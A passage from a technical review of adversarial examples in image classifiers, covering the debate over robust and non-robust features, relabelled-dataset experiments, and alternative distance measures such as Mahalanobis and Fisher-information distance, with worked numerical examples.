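| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The robust dataset shows that whether ordinary training produces a fragile network depends on the data. In a reply to comments on the paper, Engstrom and colleagues say it is also evidence against blaming fragility on any one standard ingredient, such as the network design or the method of adjusting the weights, because the new network had all of them. The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself make a network robust.

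The robustness is only partial. At a perturbation limit of 0.25, the new network scored 62.5% on test images rebuilt in the same way and 48.3% on the originals, so part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. The experiment also cannot identify robust features independently of a limit, because the network used to select them was trained to resist perturbations of a size the researchers chose.

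### Training on images with the wrong labels

The robust dataset shows that removing some features makes a network less fragile, but not that those features would have helped to classify new images. To test whether they would, Ilyas and colleagues built two datasets in which every image looks unchanged but nearly every label looks wrong.

For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class t and computed a perturbation, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, that made an ordinary network classify the image as t. They then labelled the perturbed image t. In the random-target dataset, t is a class chosen at random. In the next-class dataset, t is always the class that follows the true one in a fixed order, so that every image of one class gets the same wrong label. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified images with the true labels. They also repeated the experiment on a nine-class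 subset of ImageNet:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the ImageNet subset.

The random-target result shows that the perturbations did not exploit only quirks of the network they were designed to fool, because a new network learned something from them about real images. The next-class result also rules out robust features as the explanation for what the new network learned. In that dataset, robust features still indicate the true class, but each image is labelled as the next class, so a network that relied on those features would misclassify unmodified images.

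The two-feature example shows how a classifier can learn correct answers from wrong labels. With a limit of 0.5, an attack on the sign of S moves both A and B by 0.5 towards the target t. With only two classes, the next class is the opposite one, so y = −t. The attack therefore changes the mean of A to −4t + 0.5t = −3.5t and the mean of B to −0.2t + 0.5t = 0.3t. The best classifier for the relabelled data gives A a weight of −3.5/16 ≈ −0.22 and B a weight of 0.3/0.01 = 30. It classifies 94.9% of unmodified data correctly, although every label it was trained on was wrong. This accuracy comes from B, because the negative weight on A favours the wrong class.

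A further control supports this explanation. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the next-class perturbations from an adversarially trained network, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and predicted the next class, as it was trained to do, for 65.5% of test images. With perturbations from an ordinary network, it scored 43.7% on the true labels and predicted the next class for 16.2% of images.

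This experiment's claim that robust features still indicate the original class relies on human judgement. The argument is that the perturbation is small and that people still recognise the original object.

### Leakage of robust features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured a weakness of the random-target dataset. An attack can move a robust feature slightly towards the target, and a network can learn from even a slight shift if the labels are otherwise unrelated to that feature.

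In the two-feature example with random targets, the attack gives A an average value of 0.5t. A correlates only weakly with the new label, but a classifier that used only A would still learn to predict the sign of A, and would be right on 84.1% of unmodified inputs. A classifier trained on the random-target dataset can therefore succeed without using any non-robust feature.

Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target dataset using only the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would score 10%. He compares this with a total of 88%, but the total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, and 88% matches the result for the ImageNet subset. Robust features can therefore explain a larger share of the total than his comparison suggests, and the share could be larger still because he tested only linear features. The same kind of classifier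 trained on the next-class dataset scored 6.8%, which is below guessing, so he found no leakage there and considered the central claim of Ilyas and colleagues plausible. Engstrom and colleagues replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for building the next-class dataset. That dataset is the better evidence of the two relabelled datasets, despite the lower accuracy.

### Functions that satisfy the definition too easily

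The definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers functions that do not fit the idea behind it. Goh first looked for useful non-robust features among the main directions in which CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs vary. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. He then constructed examples by combining directions in two ways.

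One way is to add up many weak, fragile features. Suppose each input contains 100 independent numbers, each with mean 0.02y and standard deviation 0.2. Each number's sign matches the label 54.0% of the time. Their sum has mean 2y and standard deviation 2, so its sign matches the label 84.1% of the time. The sum's usefulness is 0.707, the same as A's, but its robust usefulness at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 is about −17.0. This example is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, because the fragile numbers carry information about the label.

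The other way to get a useful non-robust feature is to add noise to a robust one. Suppose C is a number with mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature A + 100C has a usefulness of 0.696, almost all of A's, but its robust usefulness at the same limit is about −8.1, because a change of 0.5 in C moves the feature by 50. The feature meets the definition even though all its usefulness comes from A and almost all its fragility comes from C.

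Goh concluded that nobody yet had a succinct definition that separates these cases. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition does not, but argued that the next-class experiment does. The examples support this. If the attacker moves every number by 0.5 towards the opposite class, a classifier trained on the relabelled sum of 100 numbers still scores 84.1% on unmodified data. A classifier trained on relabelled values of A and C learns to rely almost entirely on C, which does not help it classify unmodified inputs, and it scores 49.3%. The networks in the real experiment did much better than guessing, so contamination alone cannot explain their accuracy.

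The definition used by Balcan and colleagues avoids the problem in this example because it applies to A and C separately. That works when the input values are meaningful units and independent given the label, neither of which is true of the pixels in a photograph.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objects more generally that the definition of Ilyas and colleagues is "vacuous". He argues that every distribution has useful non-robust features under it, because for any robust feature A there is a non-robust one that agrees with A on the data. For example, a function could equal A except when A is an exact multiple of 0.01, where it is −1,000 for even multiples and +1,000 for odd ones. An input has zero probability of falling exactly on a multiple, so the function is as useful as A. But an attacker can always reach a multiple with the wrong sign by moving A by at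 most 0.01, so the function is extremely non-robust. A network is unlikely to learn such a function, but the definition doesn't exclude it. To say anything about a particular dataset, a researcher must also restrict which functions count as features, for example to those that a given kind of network tends to learn.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran also showed that a perturbation can fool a network without changing any feature that other networks could learn from. An ordinary attack makes any change to the image that pushes the network's prediction towards the target class. To get a dog classified as an aeroplane, it may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such changes, he trained ten more networks on the same task and looked for perturbations that made the original network predict the target class while the other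 ten still predicted the true class.

With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary attack. Only 0.8% of them made a newly trained network give the target class, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbations in the training images | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on next-class labels |
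|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Attack that spares the other ten networks | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the second kind learned almost nothing that helped it predict the true labels. It relied on the features that people see, which the training labels had paired with the next class, so it predicted that class.

Nakkiran's other example contains no useful non-robust features, he argues, under any reasonable definition based on the data alone. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, a little random noise and the wrong label on 10% of them. A linear classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction on almost every test image. When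 he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust because it had not yet memorised the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting errors in models will not remove the problem. They also took the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to fool other networks as support for their account. If perturbations usually work across networks because the networks have learned the same features, a new network should learn little from perturbations that fool only one.

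Their reply is less convincing on how strongly networks prefer non-robust features. They point out that their next-class network did better on the true labels than on the next-class labels (43.7% against 16.2%), which suggests that it relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, the network did better on the next-class labels (40.4% against 23.7%). With an ℓ2 attack, it did only slightly better on the true labels (33.2% against 27.3%). The two studies used different networks and limits, and the preference seems to depend on such details.

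### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, an image need not contain two separate sets of patterns, although the terms "robust" and "non-robust" can suggest that it does.

To test this, they trained networks on relabelled datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only non-robust features should help predict the label. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from the activations of a robust network, in which only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network that had learned only from non-robust ones should do no better than guessing.

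The networks trained on random targets did much better than guessing, but leakage could explain part of that. Training on a fixed wrong class for each true class is a stricter test, because robust features should then lower the networks' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, these networks scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on images rebuilt from networks of varying robustness, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence, because the CIFAR-10 margins are small enough that traces of non-robust features left in the rebuilt images might account for them.

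If Springer and colleagues are right, a feature can be non-robust without being an accident of the dataset. A network may respond to a faint version of a pattern that would be robust, and obvious to a person, at full strength. They also predicted and found that perturbations computed from robust networks fool other networks more effectively than those computed from ordinary ones.

### Storing more features than dimensions

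Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. Researchers who study networks' inner workings often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at a time.

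An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.05. Each adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 0.5. Small changes to many pixels add up in a linear classifier in much the same way, but here the effect occurs inside the network and can build up from layer to layer.

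Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks trained to compress 100 numbers into 20 units and reconstruct them. When most of the numbers are usually zero, these networks store more features than they have units. They trained 30 networks on data with different proportions of zeros and measured how much a perturbation of 10% of the average input length could increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Changing the proportion of zeros changes the data as well as the network, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend rather than created it. The networks do not assign labels, so the test is closer to the stability that Garg and colleagues define than to robust usefulness.

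Nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations as a combination of a few features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated more features than clean images did, with 2.8 times as many in the last layer under the stronger of two attacks.

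These results fit the superposition account but do not rule out others. If adversarial training makes a classifier discard useful non-robust features, it has fewer features to store, so superposition should fall. Gorton and Lewis say that they cannot estimate how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, or exclude other causes. They also suggest, but do not test, that superposition could explain why networks learn from relabelled images. Each network stores its features independently of other networks, so this explanation would require features to overlap in similar ways across separately trained networks.

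### Whether the data or the model is responsible

For a fixed distance and limit, a function's robust usefulness depends only on the distribution. At a limit of 0.5, B's robust usefulness is −1.342, whichever network uses it. Whether a classifier is fragile depends on which functions it uses. For example, on the same data and at the same limit, a classifier that uses the sign of A is far more accurate under attack than one that uses the sign of S.

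Engstrom and colleagues accept that the dataset is not solely responsible for networks' vulnerability to attack, since a distribution may contain useful non-robust features that only some kinds of network can learn. The altered datasets provide evidence that ordinary networks do learn such features from standard image collections. Nakkiran's results show that networks are also vulnerable for reasons unrelated to useful features.

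The remedy depends on the cause of the fragility. The network trained on black and white images became fragile because it fitted wrong labels, so cleaner labels or shorter training would have helped without reducing accuracy on correctly labelled images. Better training would not help in the two-feature example, because the sign of S is already the most accurate rule possible. An engineer who wants robustness at a limit of 0.5 has to train for something other than accuracy. At a limit of 0.1, the robust usefulness of A, B and S is 0.689, 0.447 and 0.543, so none of them counts as non-robust, even though the data and classifiers are the same.

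## Distance measured in units of the data's own variation

A limit of 0.5 on every input value allows the same change to input A, whose values have a spread of 4 within each class, as to input B, whose values have a spread of only 0.1. B's poor robustness comes from this difference in scale. A researcher could instead set the limit in units of each input's spread, which can be calculated from the data without anyone judging which changes matter.

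### Covariance and data-scaled distance

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. For inputs with n values, the covariance matrix Σ is the n × n table of all these numbers. Data-scaled distance, which statisticians call Mahalanobis distance, gives a perturbation δ the length

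√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

If the input values do not vary together, the length of a change δ becomes √((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)²), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of value i. Using the standard deviations within each class, a change of 0.5 in A has a length of 0.5/4 = 0.125, while the same change in B has a length of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

If the values do vary together, the length also depends on how closely the change matches the way they vary. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Suppose two such pixels each have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Brightening both by 1 has a data-scaled length of 1.03, but brightening one by 1 and darkening the other by 1 has a data-scaled length of 4.47. Both changes have an ℓ2 length of 1.41.

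Σ can describe either the spread of all the data or the spread within each class. The choice affects the numbers below but not the ranking of the features.

### Robust usefulness becomes usefulness minus ε

In Goh's formula, a linear feature loses ε‖a‖*/s of its usefulness under attack. To find the dual norm ‖a‖* for data-scaled distance, write δ = Σ^½u, where u has an ordinary straight-line length of at most 1. The change in the weighted sum aᵀx is then (Σ^½a)ᵀu, and its largest value is √(aᵀΣa). But √(aᵀΣa) is also the formula for s, the sum's standard deviation, so the ratio is 1 for every linear feature:

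robust usefulness = usefulness − ε.

Ranking linear features by robustness is therefore the same as ranking them by usefulness:

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness, ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 | Robust usefulness, data-scaled limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.707 | 0.619 | 0.207 |
| B | 0.894 | −1.342 | 0.394 |
| S = 0.25A + 20B | 0.913 | −0.936 | 0.413 |

A was the most robust of the three under the ℓ∞ limit, but it is the least robust when distance is measured in units of the data's own variation. A linear feature can still be useful but non-robust if its usefulness is below ε, but only because it is a weak predictor.

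The same happens to accuracy. Suppose the average score of a linear rule lies k within-class standard deviations on the correct side of zero. For any such rule, a perturbation with a data-scaled length of ε can move the score by at most ε standard deviations, so k falls to k − ε in the worst case. With a data-scaled limit of 0.5, k falls from 1 to 0.5 for A, from 2 to 1.5 for B and from 2.24 to 1.74 for S. The robust accuracies are then 69.1%, 93.3% and 95.9%, compared with 80.9%, 0.1% and 1.1% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5.

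The robustness curves of these rules never cross, so ranking them doesn't require choosing a limit. However, the ranking provides no information beyond standard accuracy.

Nonlinear functions can still be useful and fragile in data-scaled distance. One example is the function that equals A except at exact multiples of 0.01. An attacker needs a change of only 0.01, which is 0.0025 within-class standard deviations. Data-scaled distance can therefore reveal that a classifier behaves erratically between data points, but B no longer counts as a problem.

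### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues use data-scaled distance to explain vulnerability rather than to define robustness. They study a program that fits a Gaussian distribution to each of two classes, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The program minimises the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows as an input becomes less probable under the distribution fitted to its class. With unlimited data, it learns the true means and covariances, so in the two-feature example it classifies inputs by the sign of S.

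Their Theorem 1 concerns an attacker who tries to raise this loss but pays a penalty for the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The theorem as printed uses the plain length, but the proof relies on a penalty of c times the squared length. Consider a direction with variance σ², and an input that deviates from its class mean by v in that direction. The best attack pushes the input further out by v/(cσ² − 1), and the average loss rises by

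(1 + 1/(cσ² − 1))² − 1.

The total rise is the sum over all directions. The penalty c has to exceed 1/σ², where σ² is the smallest variance, or the attacker would gain by moving without limit.

With c = 200, the attack doubles every deviation of B and raises the loss by 3 through B, but by only 0.0006 through A. For a fixed total variance, the rise in loss is smallest when every direction has the same variance (Theorem 1). Splitting the total variance of 16.01 equally between A and B would reduce the rise from 3 to 0.0025. The data-scaled and ℓ2 distances would then differ only by a constant factor. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to a mismatch between these two distances, the data's and the attacker's.

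The loss in Theorem 1 measures how well an input fits its class, not whether the classifier gets it wrong. For example, an input of class +1 with B = 0.3 lies above its class mean of 0.2, so the attack moves it to 0.4, further from the other class. The formula also doesn't contain μ, so a direction that carries no information about the label contributes as much as a useful one with the same variance. The theorem therefore shows that a mismatch makes the fitted distributions fragile. Showing that the mismatch also causes errors requires a separate calculation, like the one that gave S a robust accuracy of 1.1%.

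Theorem 2 describes what the program learns from perturbed data. It still learns the true means, but it replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's ℓ2 limit rises. Without an attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives σ² again. A larger 1/λ adds to every variance and makes the greatest proportional difference to the smallest ones. The distance that the program learns is therefore a mixture of the data-scaled and ℓ2 distances. To keep the problem solvable, Ilyas and colleagues limit the average squared length of the perturbations instead of the length of each one, which makes little difference when inputs have many values.

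Solving for λ in the two-feature example gives:

| ℓ2 limit | Learned standard deviation of A | Learned standard deviation of B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 20 | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 8.9 | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.07 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 86.8% |

The theorem guarantees the formula only for small limits, so the last row is an extrapolation. There, the program uses a spread for B almost six times the actual one and gives B little influence. Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 rises from 1.3% for S to 78.7% for the new rule. Classifying by the sign of A alone would be slightly more accurate, at 80.9%, because the program minimised its loss rather than its number of errors.

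Ilyas and colleagues interpret adversarial training as imposing a prior (a preference fixed in advance) for features that agree with ℓ2 distance. The limit on perturbation size determines how far this preference outweighs the data.

The program in these theorems learns the distribution correctly, so its vulnerability cannot come from faulty learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that change features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights. A mismatch of distances does not explain adversarial bugs.

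### Directions in which the data barely vary

The main objection to data-scaled distance is that it can treat an imperceptible change as very large. It rates B as robust because a change of 0.5 in B is five standard deviations, whether or not a person could see it. The same problem arises with photographs, where fine-grained patterns vary much less than coarse ones. A faint fine-grained pattern spread over an image can be invisible and still have a large data-scaled length. An obvious change in overall brightness can have a small data-scaled length, because brightness varies widely between photographs.

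In the extreme case, a pixel never varies, so its variance is zero and any change to it has infinite length. Some pixels in the corners of MNIST images come close to this, since they are black in almost every image. If a corner pixel were always black, a classifier that misread every digit after someone added a grey speck there would still count as robust, because the speck would exceed any finite limit on the length of a change. Adding a constant to every variance, much as adversarial training does in Theorem 2, removes the infinite lengths, but someone has to choose the constant, and that choice determines how much the speck counts.

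A defender of data-scaled distance could reply that digits with such specks do not occur, so the distribution gives no information about how to classify them. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe how a classifier behaves on the data it will receive. It does not help an engineer who expects an attack, because an attacker can add the speck however rare specks are.

### What a change of encoding can do

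Data-scaled distance does not depend on units. Recording B in units a hundred times smaller multiplies both its values and its standard deviation by a hundred, so every distance stays the same. More generally, any invertible linear re-encoding of the data leaves these distances unchanged.

Non-linear re-encodings can change robust accuracy even when distance is measured in within-class standard deviations. Suppose someone records B³ instead of B. The sign does not change, so the rule that uses it still has a standard accuracy of 97.7%. But with the limit at half a within-class standard deviation, its robust accuracy falls from 93.3% to 47.7%. Cubing squeezes small values towards zero, so many more inputs lie within the limit of the point where the answer changes.

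There is a simple argument that a definition that no re-encoding affects cannot measure robustness in the usual sense. For two classes, let p(x) be the true probability that input x has the label +1, and f(x) the classifier's output. A re-encoding moves x but changes neither p(x) nor f(x), provided the engineer adapts the classifier to match. The joint distribution of p(x) and f(x), which describes how often each output occurs with each true probability, therefore stays the same.

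A definition that no re-encoding affects must give the same value to any two classification problems, each with its own classifier, that have the same joint distribution of f(x) and p(x). If we group the inputs in each problem by these two numbers, corresponding groups have the same probability. Inputs within a group differ only in their position, and a re-encoding can rearrange positions freely, so some re-encoding turns one problem into the other.

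Such a definition can depend only on the joint distribution of f(x) and p(x). Standard accuracy qualifies, as does the gap between it and the best possible accuracy. So does calibration, which measures whether, for example, labels given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. None of these quantities depends on neighbouring inputs. Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 does not qualify, because multiplying B by 100 raises it from 0.1% to 97.4% for a classifier that uses the sign of B.

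The argument relies on three assumptions:

- The definition uses only the classifier and the distribution, and ignores sets of inputs that have zero probability.
- Probability is spread smoothly enough that no single input holds a positive share of it, even within a group. Digital images are finite in number, so for them a definition could also use how probability is divided among individual images, but still not which images are close together.
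- Every invertible re-encoding is allowed, including those that scatter neighbouring inputs across the whole space.

The last assumption is the easiest to reject, since no engineer would store photographs in a way that scattered similar ones at random. If we allow only continuous re-encodings with continuous inverses, a definition can also use facts about connectedness, such as whether the inputs labelled "frog" form one connected region or several, and how much probability each region holds. It still could not use the distance from a photograph to the nearest such region, because a continuous re-encoding can stretch the space and change that distance. Connectedness also does not distinguish the rules based on A, B and S, because each divides the plane into two connected halves.

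When fewer re-encodings are allowed, more quantities stay the same under all of them. Data-scaled distance is unchanged by every invertible linear re-encoding, whereas ℓ2 distance is unchanged only by rotations, reflections and shifts. Choosing a distance therefore also means choosing which re-encodings should make no difference. A researcher can get the same robust accuracy in any encoding by re-encoding the set of allowed perturbed images along with everything else, but the data distribution does not determine that set.

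Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a closely related argument about anomaly detection, the task of flagging unusual inputs. Many methods flag inputs where the probability density is low, but a re-encoding lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. If the density is positive throughout a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), a continuous re-encoding can make the distribution uniform. When each input is a single number, replacing it with the share of the data below it does this. Every point then has the same density, so none looks unusual. Other re-encodings can reverse the order, so that the points that had the lowest density now have the highest.

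Le Lan and Dinh take it as a principle that continuous re-encodings should not affect which inputs count as anomalies, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible method. They accept that the encoding matters when data are limited, because it affects what a program learns easily. They conclude that anomaly detection needs explicit prior knowledge. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a re-encoding moves the unusual signal to where ordinary data are dense, so a search for low density misses it.

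These results weaken the reply that a detector could flag perturbed images as improbable, because whether an image has low density also depends on the encoding.

### The same pictures in different encodings

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, show that invertible re-encodings of the inputs can greatly change robust accuracy while leaving the best possible standard accuracy unchanged. In their example, each input consists of many values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. A classifier that is perfect on unperturbed inputs has an error rate of 2ε under an ℓ∞ attack, or 6.3% at a limit of 8/255. They then re-encode the inputs so that the label depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. A classifier can still be perfect on unperturbed inputs,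 but with 3,072 values its error rate under the same attack is at least 92%. The error rate is higher because the averages of most inputs lie very close to 0.5, and an attacker can shift the average by moving every value slightly in the same direction.

They tested this on real images by changing the contrast of CIFAR-10. Their saturation operation pushes pixel values away from the middle and towards 0 or 1. At level 8, for example, it turns brightness values of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0.31 and 0.69. They trained and tested new networks on each version, always with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for attacks:

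| Version of CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| Level 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| Level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| Level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

People can still recognise the objects, and ordinary training works almost as well at every level shown, but accuracy under attack more than doubles between levels 1 and 8. Ding and colleagues found the opposite effect on MNIST when they blurred the digits to create more intermediate greys. Standard accuracy after ordinary training stayed at about 99%, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack at a limit of 0.3 fell from 95.1% to 83.1%. The blurring may lose some information, so the CIFAR-10 results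 match the re-encoding argument more closely.

The cause is not entirely clear. Saturated pixels lie near 0 or 1, so an attack has less room to change them, but letting the attack go outside that range barely changed the CIFAR-10 results. Greater distances between classes explain only part of the effect. When Ding and colleagues shrank the original MNIST images until the classes were as close together as in a blurred version, networks still scored 94.6% under attack, compared with 91.3% for the blurred version. These figures come from one training method, so the best robust accuracy possible in each encoding may be higher.

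Ding and colleagues also raised every CIFAR-10 pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, which makes images brighter or darker. Models trained in the ordinary way hardly changed in standard accuracy, but adversarially trained models varied widely in accuracy under attack. They warn that two sets of similar pictures taken with different cameras or exposures could give quite different robustness scores.

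Most digital photographs use the sRGB standard, which applies a similar curve. For most of the range, the stored value is close to the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. Raising a stored value from 0.2 by 8/255 therefore adds about 1.1% of the maximum light, while the same step from 0.8 adds about 5.5%. The International Commission on Illumination defines a lightness scale from 0 to 100 on which equal steps are meant to look roughly equal. The two steps measure 3.6 and 2.9 on that scale, so they look similar to a person although the second adds about five times as much light.

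An ℓ∞ limit on sRGB values therefore includes a rough model of human sensitivity to brightness, even if the researcher chose the limit without considering human vision. The model is partial because the sRGB curve applies to each pixel separately and does not reflect whether the changes form a visible pattern.

### Scaling by differences between outputs

Another way to use the data's own variation is to scale the change in a network's output instead of the change in its input. Engstrom and colleagues measure the robustness of a layer f as

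R(f) = E[max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂] / E[‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂].

In the numerator, x′ ranges over a small ball around an image x. The denominator is the average difference between the layer's outputs for two randomly chosen images. A low R(f) means small perturbations change the layer's output much less than replacing the image with another does.

They used R(f) to study style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Style transfer works well with VGG and AlexNet, two older image classifiers, but fails with an ordinary ResNet-50. The older networks' predictions are not much more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but the first few layers of both networks are almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. R(f) can therefore detect robustness inside a network that is not apparent from its predictions.

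The measure R(f) does not depend on the units of the layer's output, but someone must still choose a distance and a limit to define the small ball. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, R is 0.08 for A and 1.95 for B. Multiplying B by 100 lowers its R to 0.02. If the ball is defined by data-scaled distance instead, using the spread of all the data, R is 0.44 for both features and no longer distinguishes them. R(f) also does not use the labels, so a stable but useless feature can score well.

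### Distance based on the classifier's own predictions

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, measure a perturbation by how much it changes the probabilities that a classifier gives to the labels. For a small perturbation δ, the squared length is δᵀGδ, with

G = Σᵢ pᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ.

Here Σᵢ is the sum over the classes, pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and gᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ, or how fast log pᵢ changes with each input value. Half of the squared length approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the old and new predictions. A smooth re-encoding changes δ and the gradients in ways that cancel out, so this distance, unlike data-scaled distance, is unaffected even by non-linear re-encodings.

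In the two-feature example, the best classifier gives the label +1 a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−2S)), and the length of a small perturbation is

2√(p(1 − p)) × |0.25δ_A + 20δ_B|.

Raising A by 8 and lowering B by 0.1 leaves S unchanged, so this perturbation has zero length. Zhao and colleagues point out that most networks have far fewer outputs than inputs, which creates such zero-length directions.

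If robustness meant Fisher-information distance to the nearest change of label, it would reduce to the classifier's confidence. Adding up the lengths of small steps from an input to the point where p = 0.5 gives a distance of |2 arcsin(√p) − π/2|. This is 0.93 when p = 0.9 and 0.20 when p = 0.6, whatever the values of A and B. Replacing S with 2S in the formula for p would leave every label unchanged but increase the classifier's confidence, so the classifier would appear more robust. This agrees with the re-encoding argument, which leaves only the classifier's outputs to measure.

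Zhao and colleagues instead fix the ℓ2 length of the perturbation and look for the direction that changes the predictions most, which is the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. They use that eigenvalue to measure how vulnerable the classifier is at the input. Fixing the ℓ2 length makes the measure depend on the encoding again. At an input where p = 0.5, multiplying B by 100 reduces the largest eigenvalue from about 400 to about 0.10.

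## Distance measured against examples of other classes

Data-scaled distance reflects how widely inputs vary, but not where the other classes lie. A researcher can use labelled examples to locate those classes, and then count a perturbation of a frog photograph as small if it is much smaller than the distance from that photograph to photographs of other things. People still have to label which images show frogs, but they do not have to judge whether two images look alike.

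### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured ℓ∞ distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. For every training image and every test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances were:

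| Collection | Usual limit ε | Training to training | Test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The relevant comparison is between ε and half the distance, because images of a cat and a dog can each be perturbed towards the other. This half-distance exceeds the usual ε in all four datasets, by a factor of about 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for the ImageNet subset. On MNIST, it also exceeds the larger ε of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

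Two of these minimums depend on which images are excluded. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and the ImageNet subset contains three images labelled both cat and dog. Yang and colleagues excluded these duplicates, which would have made the separation of both collections zero. They also excluded one very noisy image from SVHN and two from the ImageNet subset. Because a minimum depends only on the closest pair, removing three images out of 73,257 can change the minimum while hardly affecting a classifier's accuracy.

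### A classifier built from the distances

If the classes are separated, the simple rule of giving each input the label of its nearest class is both accurate and robust. The distance to a class is the distance to the closest input that can occur with that label.

Suppose x belongs to class y and is at least 2r from every other class. An attacker moves x by ε, which is smaller than r. The perturbed input is at most ε from class y, because x itself is in that class. It is at least 2r − ε from every other class, because the move can shorten each distance by at most ε. Since ε is smaller than r, 2r − ε is larger than ε, so class y is still the nearest and the label stays correct. With the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212, for example, an image moved by 0.05 is at most 0.05 from its own class and at least 0.162 from any other.

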